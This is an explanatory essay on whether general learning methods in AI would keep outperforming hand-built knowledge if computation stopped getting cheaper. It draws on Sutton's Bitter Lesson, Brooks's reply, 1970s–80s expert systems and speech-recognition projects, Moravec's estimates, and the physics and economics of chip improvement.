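# Would general learning methods keep winning in AI if chips stopped getting cheaper for the work they do?

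## What does the success of general methods have to do with the price of computation?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make computers do things that require intelligence in people, such as playing chess, understanding speech or answering questions. Since the field began in the 1950s, researchers have taken two broad approaches. Some have written down what a competent person knows about a task and put that knowledge into a program. Others have written a fairly simple procedure that finds good answers by searching through possibilities or by adjusting itself to examples, and run it on as much hardware as they could afford. Searching and learning have won most of the famous contests, and the large language models behind today's chatbots were made by learning.

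General learning methods need enormous amounts of arithmetic, and for decades arithmetic kept getting cheaper. The best-known reason is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This raises the questions of how much of the success came from the methods and how much from cheaper computation, and what would happen if the price stopped falling.

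### Sutton's argument

Most discussion of this question goes back to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Turing Award. Sutton claimed that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have been the most effective by a wide margin. He attributed this ultimately to Moore's law, or more broadly to the continued exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation, whatever technology causes it.

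The price of computation matters because research projects are short. Hardware is more or less fixed during a project, so a researcher who wants a better result adds human knowledge of the domain, and this works. But over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available. Methods that can use it pull ahead, while hand-built systems level off. Sutton granted that people could in principle do both. In practice they tend not to, because each approach takes time away from the other, people grow attached to their approach, and hand-built knowledge complicates a program in ways that make general methods harder to apply.

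He cited four cases as evidence. In chess, deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models won a 1970s competition against programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features.

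Sutton also said what would follow if his premise failed. He complained that most researchers had worked as if the computation available to them were constant, and added that if it were, using human knowledge would be "one of the only ways to improve performance". Anyone who accepts his lesson for the reason he gives has to take this exception seriously too.

The concession is weaker than it may look, because "one of the only ways" leaves room for others, such as better learning algorithms. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, quotes Sutton's lesson and then notes that performance for a given amount of computation and data still improves every year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, judged that in areas of AI with heavy investment, this kind of progress was having about as large an effect as Moore's law had once had on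 hardware.

Near the end of the essay, Sutton made a second argument that does not depend on prices. He wrote that the contents of minds, such as space, objects and other agents, are endlessly complex. People will never finish writing them down, he argued, so they should build in only the methods that can discover them. If he is right, general methods would lose what kept improving them if prices stopped falling, but the world would still be just as hard to describe by hand.

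### Three kinds of method

General learning methods, such as training neural networks, improve with more computation and data and need little task-specific knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi and learned each game by playing against itself, as the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen recounts in his notes on Sutton's essay.

Knowledge engineering means building a system by having people write down what it should know about one domain, as rules, features or models. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, are the usual example, but Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, also used a lot of it. Deep Blue evaluated roughly 200 million positions per second, which is why Sutton counts it as a win for search. It also scored those positions on some 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge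 of chess. One rule gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open file if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn. Nielsen calls the machine a hybrid, which seems right.

The third kind, efficiency engineering, is human design work that lets a general learning method reach the same performance with less computation. One example is convolution, a standard design for networks that process images. The network applies the same small filter at every position in the picture, so it does not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. A person devised this using a fact about images, but the network still learns the rest from data and improves with more computation.

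The last two are not always easy to tell apart. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on problems in lattice field theory that are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the symmetries of the physics. Building in symmetries could count as either. The distinction still matters, because scarce computation could make human ingenuity more valuable without bringing back hand-written rules.

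### Cheap, getting cheaper, and plentiful

Compute is the amount of computation available or used. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and measure a chip's speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys, adjusted for inflation. Its level and its growth rate are separate quantities, and both differ from the compute stock, which is the total capacity of all AI chips in working order.

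An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose a dollar buys 1 billion FLOP/s in year 0, and this figure doubles every two years until year 10, then stays constant. Suppose also that the world spends $10 billion on AI chips at the start of every year, and that each chip lasts five years.

| Year | FLOP/s per dollar | Growth over the previous year | Compute stock (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
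| 0 | 1 billion | 41% | 0.03 × 10²¹ |
| 10 | 32 billion | 41% | 0.90 × 10²¹ |
| 12 | 32 billion | 0% | 1.35 × 10²¹ |
| 14 | 32 billion | 0% | 1.60 × 10²¹ |
| 16 | 32 billion | 0% | 1.60 × 10²¹ |

After year 10 the growth rate is zero, but a dollar still buys 32 times what it bought at the start, so a laboratory can still afford everything it could in year 10. The stock grows by another 78%, because new chips keep replacing older and weaker ones. From year 14 it is flat unless people spend more or keep their chips running longer. A stall is a period like this, in which price-performance improves much more slowly than before or not at all, but computation doesn't become more expensive.

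Sutton attributes the success of general methods to the exponential fall in the price of computation. But his mechanism depends on how much computation a program gets, and price is only one influence on that. Hernandez and Brown split the growth in computation behind the largest AI experiments into a part from better hardware and a part from more money and more chips running in parallel. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, an economist's rereading of Sutton's essay, similarly argues that a method may scale well in principle, but nobody sees it until investors pay for the hardware. So a stall in prices would not by itself produce the situation in Sutton's parenthesis, because the quantity of computation would also have to stop growing.

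### What would count as winning

In the weakest sense, general methods "keep winning" if they hold their lead on tasks where they already beat other approaches. An end to falling chip prices seems unlikely to threaten that lead. AlphaZero would play just as well if chips never improved again, and anyone trying to beat it with hand-written chess knowledge would face an equally strong opponent.

General methods are less certain to take over new tasks, because some tasks may need more computation than anyone can yet buy. *GATE* cites a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1976 that the human visual cortex had 1.6 million times the processing power of the vision systems of the day. At the pace of Moore's law, that gap would close in about forty years, around 2016. If chips had stopped improving halfway, in 1996, a laboratory with an unchanged budget would still have needed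 about 1,600 times as much computing power as it could buy. It could have spent more, found better algorithms, done some of both, or left the task undone.

Of the three, improving as fast as before is the most vulnerable to a stall in chip prices. Moravec observed in 1998 that AI performance tends to improve at the rate that researchers get faster hardware. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites that remark alongside Sutton's essay and treats both as being about the critical role of improving price-performance. If they are right, AI will improve more slowly when hardware does, unless something else speeds up. A stall could therefore slow AI progress even if general methods kept all their existing leads.

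Much also depends on when chips stop getting cheaper. Nielsen objects that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. He also guesses, admittedly without evidence, that a program built like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. If he is right, a complete freeze in computing prices that year could have kept Deep Blue's hybrid approach ahead for a very long time. A freeze after AlphaZero would have kept AlphaZero's approach ahead instead.

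### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay about a week after it appeared. His reply, *A Better Lesson*, gave six reasons for thinking Sutton wrong. Some are about where human ingenuity goes and would hold whatever chips cost. The others are about hardware and cost, so they bear directly on what would happen if chips stopped getting cheaper.

Brooks argued that human ingenuity was still needed but had moved to designing the convolutional front end of an image network, choosing the rest of its architecture and assembling its training data. He cited a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would do that, since stop signs are red, but the network had no stable representation of colour. Brooks wrote that fixing this by collecting and labelling more pictures builds in knowledge just as surely as adding a colour-processing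 stage would. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, raises the same issue for language models by asking whose knowledge they contain. Rogers also separates a "hard" reading of Sutton, that scale is all one needs, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. A stall in chip price declines could undermine only the hard reading, because the soft one describes what has already happened.

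One example of human ingenuity, convolution, does bear on the cost of training. Brooks pointed out that a network without it would have to learn that objects can appear anywhere in the frame, which would raise that cost by many orders of magnitude. While chips are getting cheaper, a laboratory that passes up such a saving can wait for cheaper hardware to make up for it. If prices stopped falling, the extra cost would be permanent, so efficiency engineering would become more valuable.

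Brooks reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take two hundred years instead of ten. Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power, had broken down around 2006, so more performance now required more electricity. Self-driving cars already needed about 2,500 watts for computing, far more than a small robot could supply. Designers were responding with special-purpose chips for running trained networks, but Brooks expected each design to lock its owners into one kind of network. If he was right, a field that relied on specialised chips to get through a stall would give up some generality.

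This is all relevant, but it proves less than Brooks wanted. His twenty-year figure concerns a single chip, and the price and total supply of computation need not follow the same trend. He also thought it unsustainable that only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks, but those companies kept paying. By early 2026, according to Econlib, private investment in AI in the United States was on course to exceed $100 billion a year. Nielsen expected Moore's law to fade gradually and Sutton's lesson to weaken with it, but guessed that computation per dollar might still grow by a factor of a million over a few decades, partly through specialised chips and stacking circuits in three dimensions.

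Brooks's closing proposal, to compare methods by their total cost, including human ingenuity and carbon emissions, has held up better. If computation stopped getting cheaper, its price would stay at the last level it reached, so the stall alone would not change which method has the lower total cost on any task. Hand-built knowledge would keep the tasks on which it was already cheaper, instead of losing more of them to falling computation prices.

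### What Sutton has said since

Sutton's later statements depend on hardware improvements to varying degrees. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) repeated the original premise that Moore's law brings steady exponential increases in computing power, so researchers should favour methods that scale in proportion. They added that computing power is never infinite, and that using it efficiently matters more as it grows, because computing power then determines more of what a system can do. They still considered human insight into a particular problem a poor use of researchers' effort.

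In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutton that hand-tuning by researchers does work but scales much worse than compute, which grows exponentially. Sutton agreed. A few minutes later he called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said that it need not apply to the next seventy years. They were discussing what happens once millions of AI systems can do research, and he was setting his essay aside to get to a question that interested him more. The remark shows that Sutton does not regard the lesson as a law of nature, but it leaves open what he expects if computation stopped getting cheaper.

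In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, Sutton emphasized a different reason, which doesn't involve the falling price of chips. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said that building knowledge into AI systems feels satisfying, then plateaus, and eventually holds progress back. Such a plateau could occur with any hardware, although the approach that overtakes it still needs computation to scale.

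Sutton wrote the essay that people cite in favour of brute force, but his current project relies on both efficiency and cheaper hardware. He left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own* quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". One of the lab's algorithms tries to make a general method more efficient by learning which signals in a stream of experience predict anything, so that the network does not absorb the noise.

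The lab's goal is an agent with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that learns continually on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Javed conceded that this is impossible with present technology, since just storing that many parameters would probably use more than 20 watts. Sutton replied that Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, would bring a hundredfold improvement in ten years. He estimated that a system that needs 2,000 watts today would then need only 20. If hardware stopped improving, that hundredfold gain would have to come from something other than hardware.

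## Did hand-built knowledge win when computers were weak?

The 1970s and 1980s are the nearest historical test of Sutton's exception. A large computer at a university AI laboratory then executed at most about a million instructions per second, and several people usually shared it. Knowledge engineering had its greatest successes in those years with expert systems, which matched human specialists at a few narrow tasks and did work that conventional software could not. But expert systems had almost no competition from learning systems. And in the one large project that compared designs by both their accuracy and the amount of computation they needed, the best system searched more widely than its closest rival.

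### DENDRAL and Feigenbaum's thesis

The earliest AI programs, such as the General Problem Solver of the late 1950s, relied on search methods that assumed little about the problem. The computation these methods need grows quickly, because the number of possibilities multiplies with every step.

DENDRAL, which a group at Stanford began in 1965, used chemistry to avoid most of that computation. It was designed to work out the structure of an organic molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the fragments the molecule breaks into. The atoms in a chemical formula can often fit together in thousands of ways. DENDRAL could generate all of them, but it used chemists' rules about which fragments indicate which groups of atoms to eliminate most candidates in advance. It then predicted a spectrum for each remaining structure and compared it with the real one.

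Edward Feigenbaum, one of the project's leaders, concluded that a program's power comes mainly from what it knows about its domain, and much less from how it reasons. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues name DENDRAL and the medical program MYCIN as major achievements of this philosophy in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. Feigenbaum's thesis goes further than Sutton's exception, because if expertise consists mostly of knowledge, a program needs that knowledge even on a fast computer. But the thesis leaves open how the program gets its knowledge. In the 1970s people typed it in, but a network that learned its chemistry from examples would satisfy the thesis just as well.

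### How a chain of rules works

An expert system has two parts, as LIMSWiki's *Expert system* explains: a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies the rules to the facts of a case. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating serious infections. The following four rules are invented, but they work the way MYCIN's did:

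1. If the patient has a persistent headache and a stiff neck, then the infection is meningitis (0.8).
2. If the infection is meningitis and the symptoms began more than a week before admission, then the cause is tuberculosis (0.5).
3. If the infection is meningitis and the patient has lived with someone who has tuberculosis, then the cause is tuberculosis (0.6).
4. If the certainty of tuberculosis is above 0.2, then the treatment must cover tuberculosis.

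The numbers in parentheses are certainty factors, which measure how strongly a specialist thinks the conclusion follows when the conditions definitely hold, from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

The inference engine works backwards from the goal of choosing a treatment. Rule 4 requires a value for tuberculosis, so the engine looks for rules that conclude something about tuberculosis and finds rules 2 and 3. Both require a value for meningitis, which leads to rule 1. No rule concludes anything about headaches, so the program prints a question for the doctor. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from June 1978, begins with instructions that let doctors qualify answers they are unsure of.

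Suppose the doctor is certain of the headache, the week of symptoms and the contact with tuberculosis, but only 0.9 certain of the stiff neck. A set of conditions counts as only as certain as its weakest member, so rule 1 gives meningitis a certainty of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Rule 2 then gives tuberculosis 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36, and rule 3 gives it 0.72 × 0.6 = 0.43. When two rules support the same conclusion, the second one closes part of the remaining distance to 1:

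0.36 + 0.43 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.64

This is above 0.2, so the treatment must cover tuberculosis.

The whole chain takes about half a dozen arithmetic operations and a few comparisons, so even a slow, shared computer could run it. But the program doesn't adjust the 0.5 in rule 2 when patients turn out not to have tuberculosis, so a person has to notice the error and change the number.

### MYCIN against the specialists

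*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a test of MYCIN on ten difficult meningitis cases. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked the cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended drugs from the same written summaries. Including the treatment the patients had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

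The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the Stanford specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN covered every treatable organism, while only three of the five specialists did. The hospital's own doctors also covered them all, but often by prescribing two or three drugs when one or none was needed.

MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, so it is safer to say that it matched the specialists than that it beat them. The evaluation covered only ten cases, and people had already examined the patients and written up the findings. Stanford never put MYCIN into routine clinical use. Still, MYCIN performed a hard task at expert level on a 1970s computer, and no learning system of the time came close.

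### R1 at Digital Equipment

The most famous commercial expert system was R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital called it XCON. Customers ordering a VAX-11/780 computer could choose from about 420 components, so someone had to check each order, add missing parts and work out where everything went. Digital had tried several times to automate this with conventional software and failed.

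*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a program that configured computer orders and had 772 rules in June 1980. One rule connected a disk drive with two ports to two controllers of the right type if both were free. An average order had 90 components and took about 1,000 rule applications, or 2.5 minutes of processor time on a PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories. In a trial on 50 orders, six experts found 12 mistakes, all of which McDermott could fix. By that June, R1 had configured more than 500 more orders.

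R1's rules would have been useful even on a much faster computer. At each of the roughly 1,000 steps, there were about three possible continuations. Trying every combination would have meant following 3¹⁰⁰⁰ paths, which no improvement in chips could have made practical. A cleverer search would not have tried them all, but it would still have needed information about which parts fit together. Almost all of R1's rules picked out an acceptable step directly, so the program rarely had to backtrack.

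R1 had more trouble in regular use than in the trial. McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* that Digital's plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders from May to December 1980. Roughly a fifth of the reports were false alarms, and another fifth came from errors in the input. The remaining three fifths, about a quarter of all orders, involved wrong component data or wrong or missing rules. Digital had expected R1 to get at least 90% of orders right.

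Keeping R1 up to date took more and more work. The program grew from about 250 rules as a prototype in April 1979 to 850 at the end of 1980, 2,500 by 1984 and 6,200 by 1987. Digital planned a staff of 12 for its first year of running it. Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside Digital, reports that the company needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over maintenance. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Wright (1993) cites Digital's estimate that 40–50% of its product knowledge changed every year. If R1's rules changed at the upper rate, Digital would have had to change about 3,000 a year at the program's 1987 size.

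Later histories credit R1 with saving Digital tens of millions of dollars a year. McDermott's 1980 paper and Polit's account give no figure for savings, so that number is hard to compare with the cost of upkeep.

### Moravec's case for raw power

While these systems were being built, Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford, argued that the field was short of computing power. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) estimated that computers were too weak by a factor of about a million. Besides his figure for vision, he made a cruder estimate of the whole nervous system's capacity. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. By the same kind of measure, a PDP-10 computer managed at most about 10 million.

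Moravec thought that this shortage of computing power distorted research. He claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed, but that no machine could run them. Researchers therefore put their effort into finding solutions that needed less computation, even where they had no evidence that any existed. He compared this to designing an ideal aeroplane from first principles without an engine strong enough to get a bad one off the ground.

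He also expected the shortage to end soon. The price of electronics had fallen tenfold every five years, and he predicted that it would fall a hundredfold over the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. By about 1986, he thought, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a human brain. He was far too optimistic, and Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected the necessary hardware to reach cheap machines in the 2020s.

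*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (May 1976) is an unsigned reply in the files of John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory. It calls the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false" and doubts that existing ideas would be enough even with a billion times the processing power. It also argues that if speed were the only obstacle, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision in slow motion. By his own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one large image in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and a newer model could do it in nine hours. He had already used several times that much computer time without demonstrating human-level vision.

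I find no good answer to this in Moravec's essay as far as running a finished program goes.

 

But developing a program takes hundreds of runs, and few researchers would get through them at two days per image. Even according to the reply, the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

### What a small neural network needed

The PDP-10 in Moravec's essay had 262,144 words of memory, or about 1.2 megabytes, and used 10 kilowatts. In practice, nobody got its peak speed of a million instructions per second. Moravec estimated that sharing the machine cut each user's speed by a factor of ten, and that writing in a high-level language instead of machine code cut it by another factor of ten.

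For comparison, networks that read handwritten digits at the end of the 1980s had about 10,000 parameters, or weights. Training a network of that size takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each example, so 20 passes through 7,000 examples come to about 8.4 billion operations. A PDP-10 would need a little over two hours at one operation per instruction. Floating-point arithmetic took several times longer than a simple instruction, so a day is more realistic, or a week or more on a shared machine. The weights would fill about 4% of the memory, and the examples could come from disk or tape.

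So a laboratory in 1976 could have slowly trained a small network. But backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight should change, became widely known only in 1986, and few large collections of digitised examples existed. Computers of the time could not have trained larger networks by any method. The network that transformed computer vision in 2012 had about 60 million weights, more than 200 times the number of words in a PDP-10's memory.

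AI researchers' computation stayed scarce even though its price was falling quickly. Moravec (1998) complained that advanced AI and robotics systems had been stuck at about a million instructions per second for decades, while computing power per dollar doubled every two years or faster. Both can be true only if researchers kept moving to cheaper machines.

### The speech understanding project

In 1971 a group of scientists set targets for a five-year speech-understanding programme funded by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. By 1976 a system was to understand connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and an artificial grammar, and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. The targets allowed about 300 million instructions per second of speech, on a machine roughly a hundred times faster than a PDP-10, so the planners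 were counting on better hardware.

Carnegie Mellon built the two best systems. Hearsay-II divided its knowledge among independent programs called knowledge sources. One cut the sound into phonetic segments, and others proposed syllables, words or phrases. They communicated through a shared store called the blackboard. If "till" and "tell" were both candidates for the same stretch of sound, for example, a knowledge source for grammar could extend each into a longer phrase, and another could check the added words against the recording. A scheduler picked the most promising step, because trying everything would have taken too long. In one experiment, this scheduling lowered the error rate from 48% to 29% and cut processing time by more than half.

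Harpy did most of this work in advance. A compiler built one network of 15,000 nodes from the grammar, the pronunciations of each word and rules for how neighbouring words run together. Every complete path through the network was a permitted sentence. Compiling it took 13 hours on a PDP-10. To recognise a sentence, Harpy went through the sound one segment at a time, extended every surviving path and dropped those that scored too far below the best. It therefore kept more paths where the sound was ambiguous than where one path stood out. It typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes.

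| System | Built by | Errors in meaning | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 target | – | under 10% | about 300 |
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 9% (simpler grammar), 26% (harder grammar) | 85 |
| HWIM | Bolt Beranek and Newman | 56% | 500 |
| SDC's system | System Development Corporation | 76% | 92 |

Only the Harpy and Hearsay-II results are directly comparable, because the other systems had different tasks. For example, HWIM's travel-planning language allowed about six times as many possible next words as Harpy's. Hearsay-II's 9% error rate comes from about two dozen sentences, so it represents roughly two mistakes. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy, who worked on both Carnegie Mellon systems, reports a 16% error rate for Hearsay-II in a larger test with Harpy's grammar. Harpy's error rate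 was lower than either figure.

Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, thought Harpy did better mainly because searching its compiled network took so little computation. Harpy could keep considering doubtful paths for longer, so it was less likely to discard the right answer early. It also had better rules for how words run together, which Erman's group attributed to accidents of development. Because each run took less computation, Harpy's builders could also test and tune it more.

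Sutton's essay presents this contest as a win for statistical methods over human knowledge, which is only partly right. Harpy used the same hand-written grammar as Hearsay-II and the same method of segmenting sound. The statistical system was Harpy's predecessor, Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon in 1974. Dragon searched every path through a network of probabilities. According to Reddy, it got 51% of sentences wrong, against 69% for the earlier Hearsay-I, but ran five to ten times slower. Harpy kept Dragon's single network, left out its transition probabilities and pruned the search. These changes were close to efficiency engineering, which suggests that the best approach on weak hardware was a broad search that people had worked hard to speed up.

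Harpy also depended on computation getting cheaper. Its network grew very large as the language became more complex, and Erman and colleagues mention falling memory and processing costs as one response to this problem. If prices had stopped falling in 1976, Harpy's successors would have needed tricks such as keeping the network on disk, which Carnegie Mellon was already trying.

### Why expert systems declined

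By the mid-1980s expert systems had attracted far more attention than their use justified. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes its system as one of very few rule-based systems ever to enter operation. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a recollection by someone who worked closely with AI vendors in the 1980s, says the business never grew very large.

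One problem was that expert systems were brittle. They could perform like specialists on familiar cases and fail badly on cases just outside them. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) noted in *Expert Systems* that rule-based systems were narrow and often gave no sign of having reached their limits. Systems that reasoned from deeper principles might have coped better, but they were usually too slow for real problems on the computers of the day. Scarce computation therefore made simple rules attractive, but it also kept builders of expert systems from replacing those rules with something more robust.

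Getting the knowledge out of people was also slow. McDermott found that Digital's experts could often explain what R1 lacked only after seeing it make a mistake. They once assured him they had told him everything about two subtasks, but they were wrong. Even after the rules were right, they had to be updated when the products changed.

The collapse of the Lisp machine market also hurt the companies selling expert systems. Many expert systems were written in the programming language Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics sold expensive computers designed to run it. Around 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations became fast enough to run Lisp well, and demand for the special machines collapsed. This shows that falling chip prices can ruin the market for specialised hardware, but it is weak evidence about whether rules worked. R1 ran on Digital's ordinary computers, and Digital was already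 moving it off Lisp, a change expected to cut the time per order from 15 minutes to about 1.5.

### How much scarcity explains

Scarce computation clearly helped hand-built knowledge. Rules took little computation to run, and in DENDRAL and Hearsay-II they replaced searches that were too large for the computers of the time. Moravec's diagnosis looks broadly right for vision and large-vocabulary speech, where useful networks would have needed thousands of times more computation.

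For R1 and MYCIN, missing methods and data seem to have mattered more than slow computers, and a computer a thousand times faster would not have supplied either. McDermott blamed R1's tangled rules partly on "our current ignorance of how to build programs that can learn". Even with a good learning algorithm, he would have had little to train it on, because most of the computers Digital sold were one of a kind and much of the information about components was not in machine-readable form. MYCIN's builders drew on hundreds of patient records from three hospitals. These were enough to help a specialist write rules, but they provided few examples for training a network.

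Expert systems also won against people and conventional programs, not against general learning methods running on the same hardware. Their success is therefore weak evidence that hand-built knowledge is the better choice when computing power is scarce but a good learning method is available.

A stall today would also differ from the 1970s, when computation was scarce but, by Moravec's count, getting ten times cheaper every five years. It would begin with an enormous amount of computing power already in use. A single Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, about a billion times the peak instruction rate of Moravec's PDP-10. Researchers would also still have backpropagation, their datasets and the networks they had already trained, none of which McDermott could have used in 1979.

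## Why has computation kept getting cheaper, and what could stop it?

The H100's billion-fold lead over Moravec's PDP-10 came from several kinds of improvement. Until about 2006, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Since then, chipmakers have mostly added more transistors, built circuits specialised for neural networks, used fewer bits for each number, and joined several chips in one package. Shrinking transistors kept improving chips for decades because engineers could repeat it, whereas they can go from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones only once.

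### Dennard scaling

A transistor is an electrical switch. Switching it charges or discharges a small capacitance, which takes energy. The power it uses is

P = C V² f

where C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the number of switching cycles per second. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor. Suppose they halve everything:

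| Quantity | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance (C) | × 1/2 | A quarter of the area, but half the gap between the charged surfaces |
| Voltage (V) | × 1/2 | Keeps the electric field in the thinner layers the same |
| Frequency (f) | × 2 | The transistor switches in half the time |
| Power per transistor | × 1/4 | 1/2 × (1/2)² × 2 |
| Transistors per unit of area | × 4 | Half the length and half the width |
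| Power per unit of area | × 1 | 4 × 1/4 |

The new chip has four times as many transistors in the same area, and each switches twice as often, so it can do eight times the work without more power or cooling. If a square millimetre of silicon costs the same to process as before, each operation costs an eighth as much.

This depended on lowering the voltage, and leakage stopped that. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and designers have to lower the threshold along with the supply voltage or the transistor becomes slow. Below its threshold, a transistor still leaks a little current. At room temperature, the gate voltage must fall by 60 millivolts to cut that current tenfold, even in an ideal transistor of the usual kind. Lowering the threshold from 0.42 to 0.30 volts therefore raises the leakage a hundredfold. Shrinking the transistor doesn't improve the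 60-millivolt figure, because it depends on the thermal energy of electrons. By the mid-2000s the insulating layer under the gate was also only a few atoms thick, and electrons were tunnelling through it.

Supply voltages had fallen from 5 volts to about 1 volt by then, and have fallen only slightly since. With the voltage fixed, halving a transistor's dimensions and doubling its frequency leaves its power unchanged, so power per unit of area rises fourfold. If the frequency stays constant, power per unit of area still doubles. Designers responded by holding clock speeds nearly constant and leaving parts of the chip switched off at any moment, which engineers call dark silicon. An Steegen of imec, a Belgian research institute that plans chip technology with the large manufacturers, called the earlier period the "happy scaling era" and said that the number of transistors had kept doubling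 since, but with diminishing returns.

After Dennard scaling ended, new transistors no longer made a single stream of instructions much faster, so extra performance had to come from doing more operations at once. Neural networks suited this because they consist largely of multiplications that can run in parallel.

### What made the H100 better than the P100

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research institute that tracks AI hardware, compares two of Nvidia's leading chips. The P100 cost $5,700 in 2016, and the H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, but the H100 did 17 times as much computation per dollar. Each H100 was therefore about 100 times as fast as a P100. Nvidia's published specifications allow a rough breakdown:

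| Source of the gain | Factor | Can engineers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Denser transistors | 3.9 | Yes, but in smaller and more expensive steps |
| Larger chip | 1.3 | No, the H100 is close to the largest chip a lithography machine can print in one exposure |
| Higher clock speed | 1.2 | Hardly |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones | 2 | Once or twice more |
| Matrix units and other design changes | about 8 | Mostly not |

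Density was the most dependable of these for decades. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years, as imec's Samavedam recounts. Brooks explains in *The End of Moore's Law* that density grows faster than features shrink. Doubling the number of components in an area requires features only 1.41 times smaller in each direction. Twenty-five doublings require features about 5,800 times smaller, but they put 33.5 million times as many components on the chip.

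Matrix units are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers. An ordinary processor core fetches an instruction and its inputs for each multiplication, and the fetching can take more energy than the arithmetic. A matrix unit can load two blocks of four by four numbers and do all 64 multiplications on one instruction. Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, so matrix units saved a great deal of energy. But once a chip does nearly all its arithmetic this way, designers have little left to move to matrix units. They can still make the units larger, but that takes more transistors.

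Shorter numbers help because they need smaller circuits and less memory. Epoch AI estimates, as a rule of thumb, that halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. A 32-bit format can distinguish about 4 billion values, while a 4-bit format has 16 codes. One common 4-bit format represents 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with their negatives. A network can work with such coarse numbers if each small group of them shares a scale factor, which lets the same 16 codes represent large values in one group and tiny ones in another.

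Shortening the numbers a chip works with from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings and makes the chip about eight times faster. Two more halvings would reach one bit, the shortest possible length. Epoch thinks developers had used up most of the easy gains by 2025.

Gains from packaging are easier to repeat. TSMC (2026), the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, already makes packages 5.5 times as large as the area its machines can expose at once. It plans to reach 14 times that area in 2028, enough for about ten large computing chips and 20 stacks of memory. Short connections inside a package save time and energy, but the buyer still pays for every chip in it. Packaging therefore raises performance per package more than performance per dollar.

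### How quickly price-performance is improving

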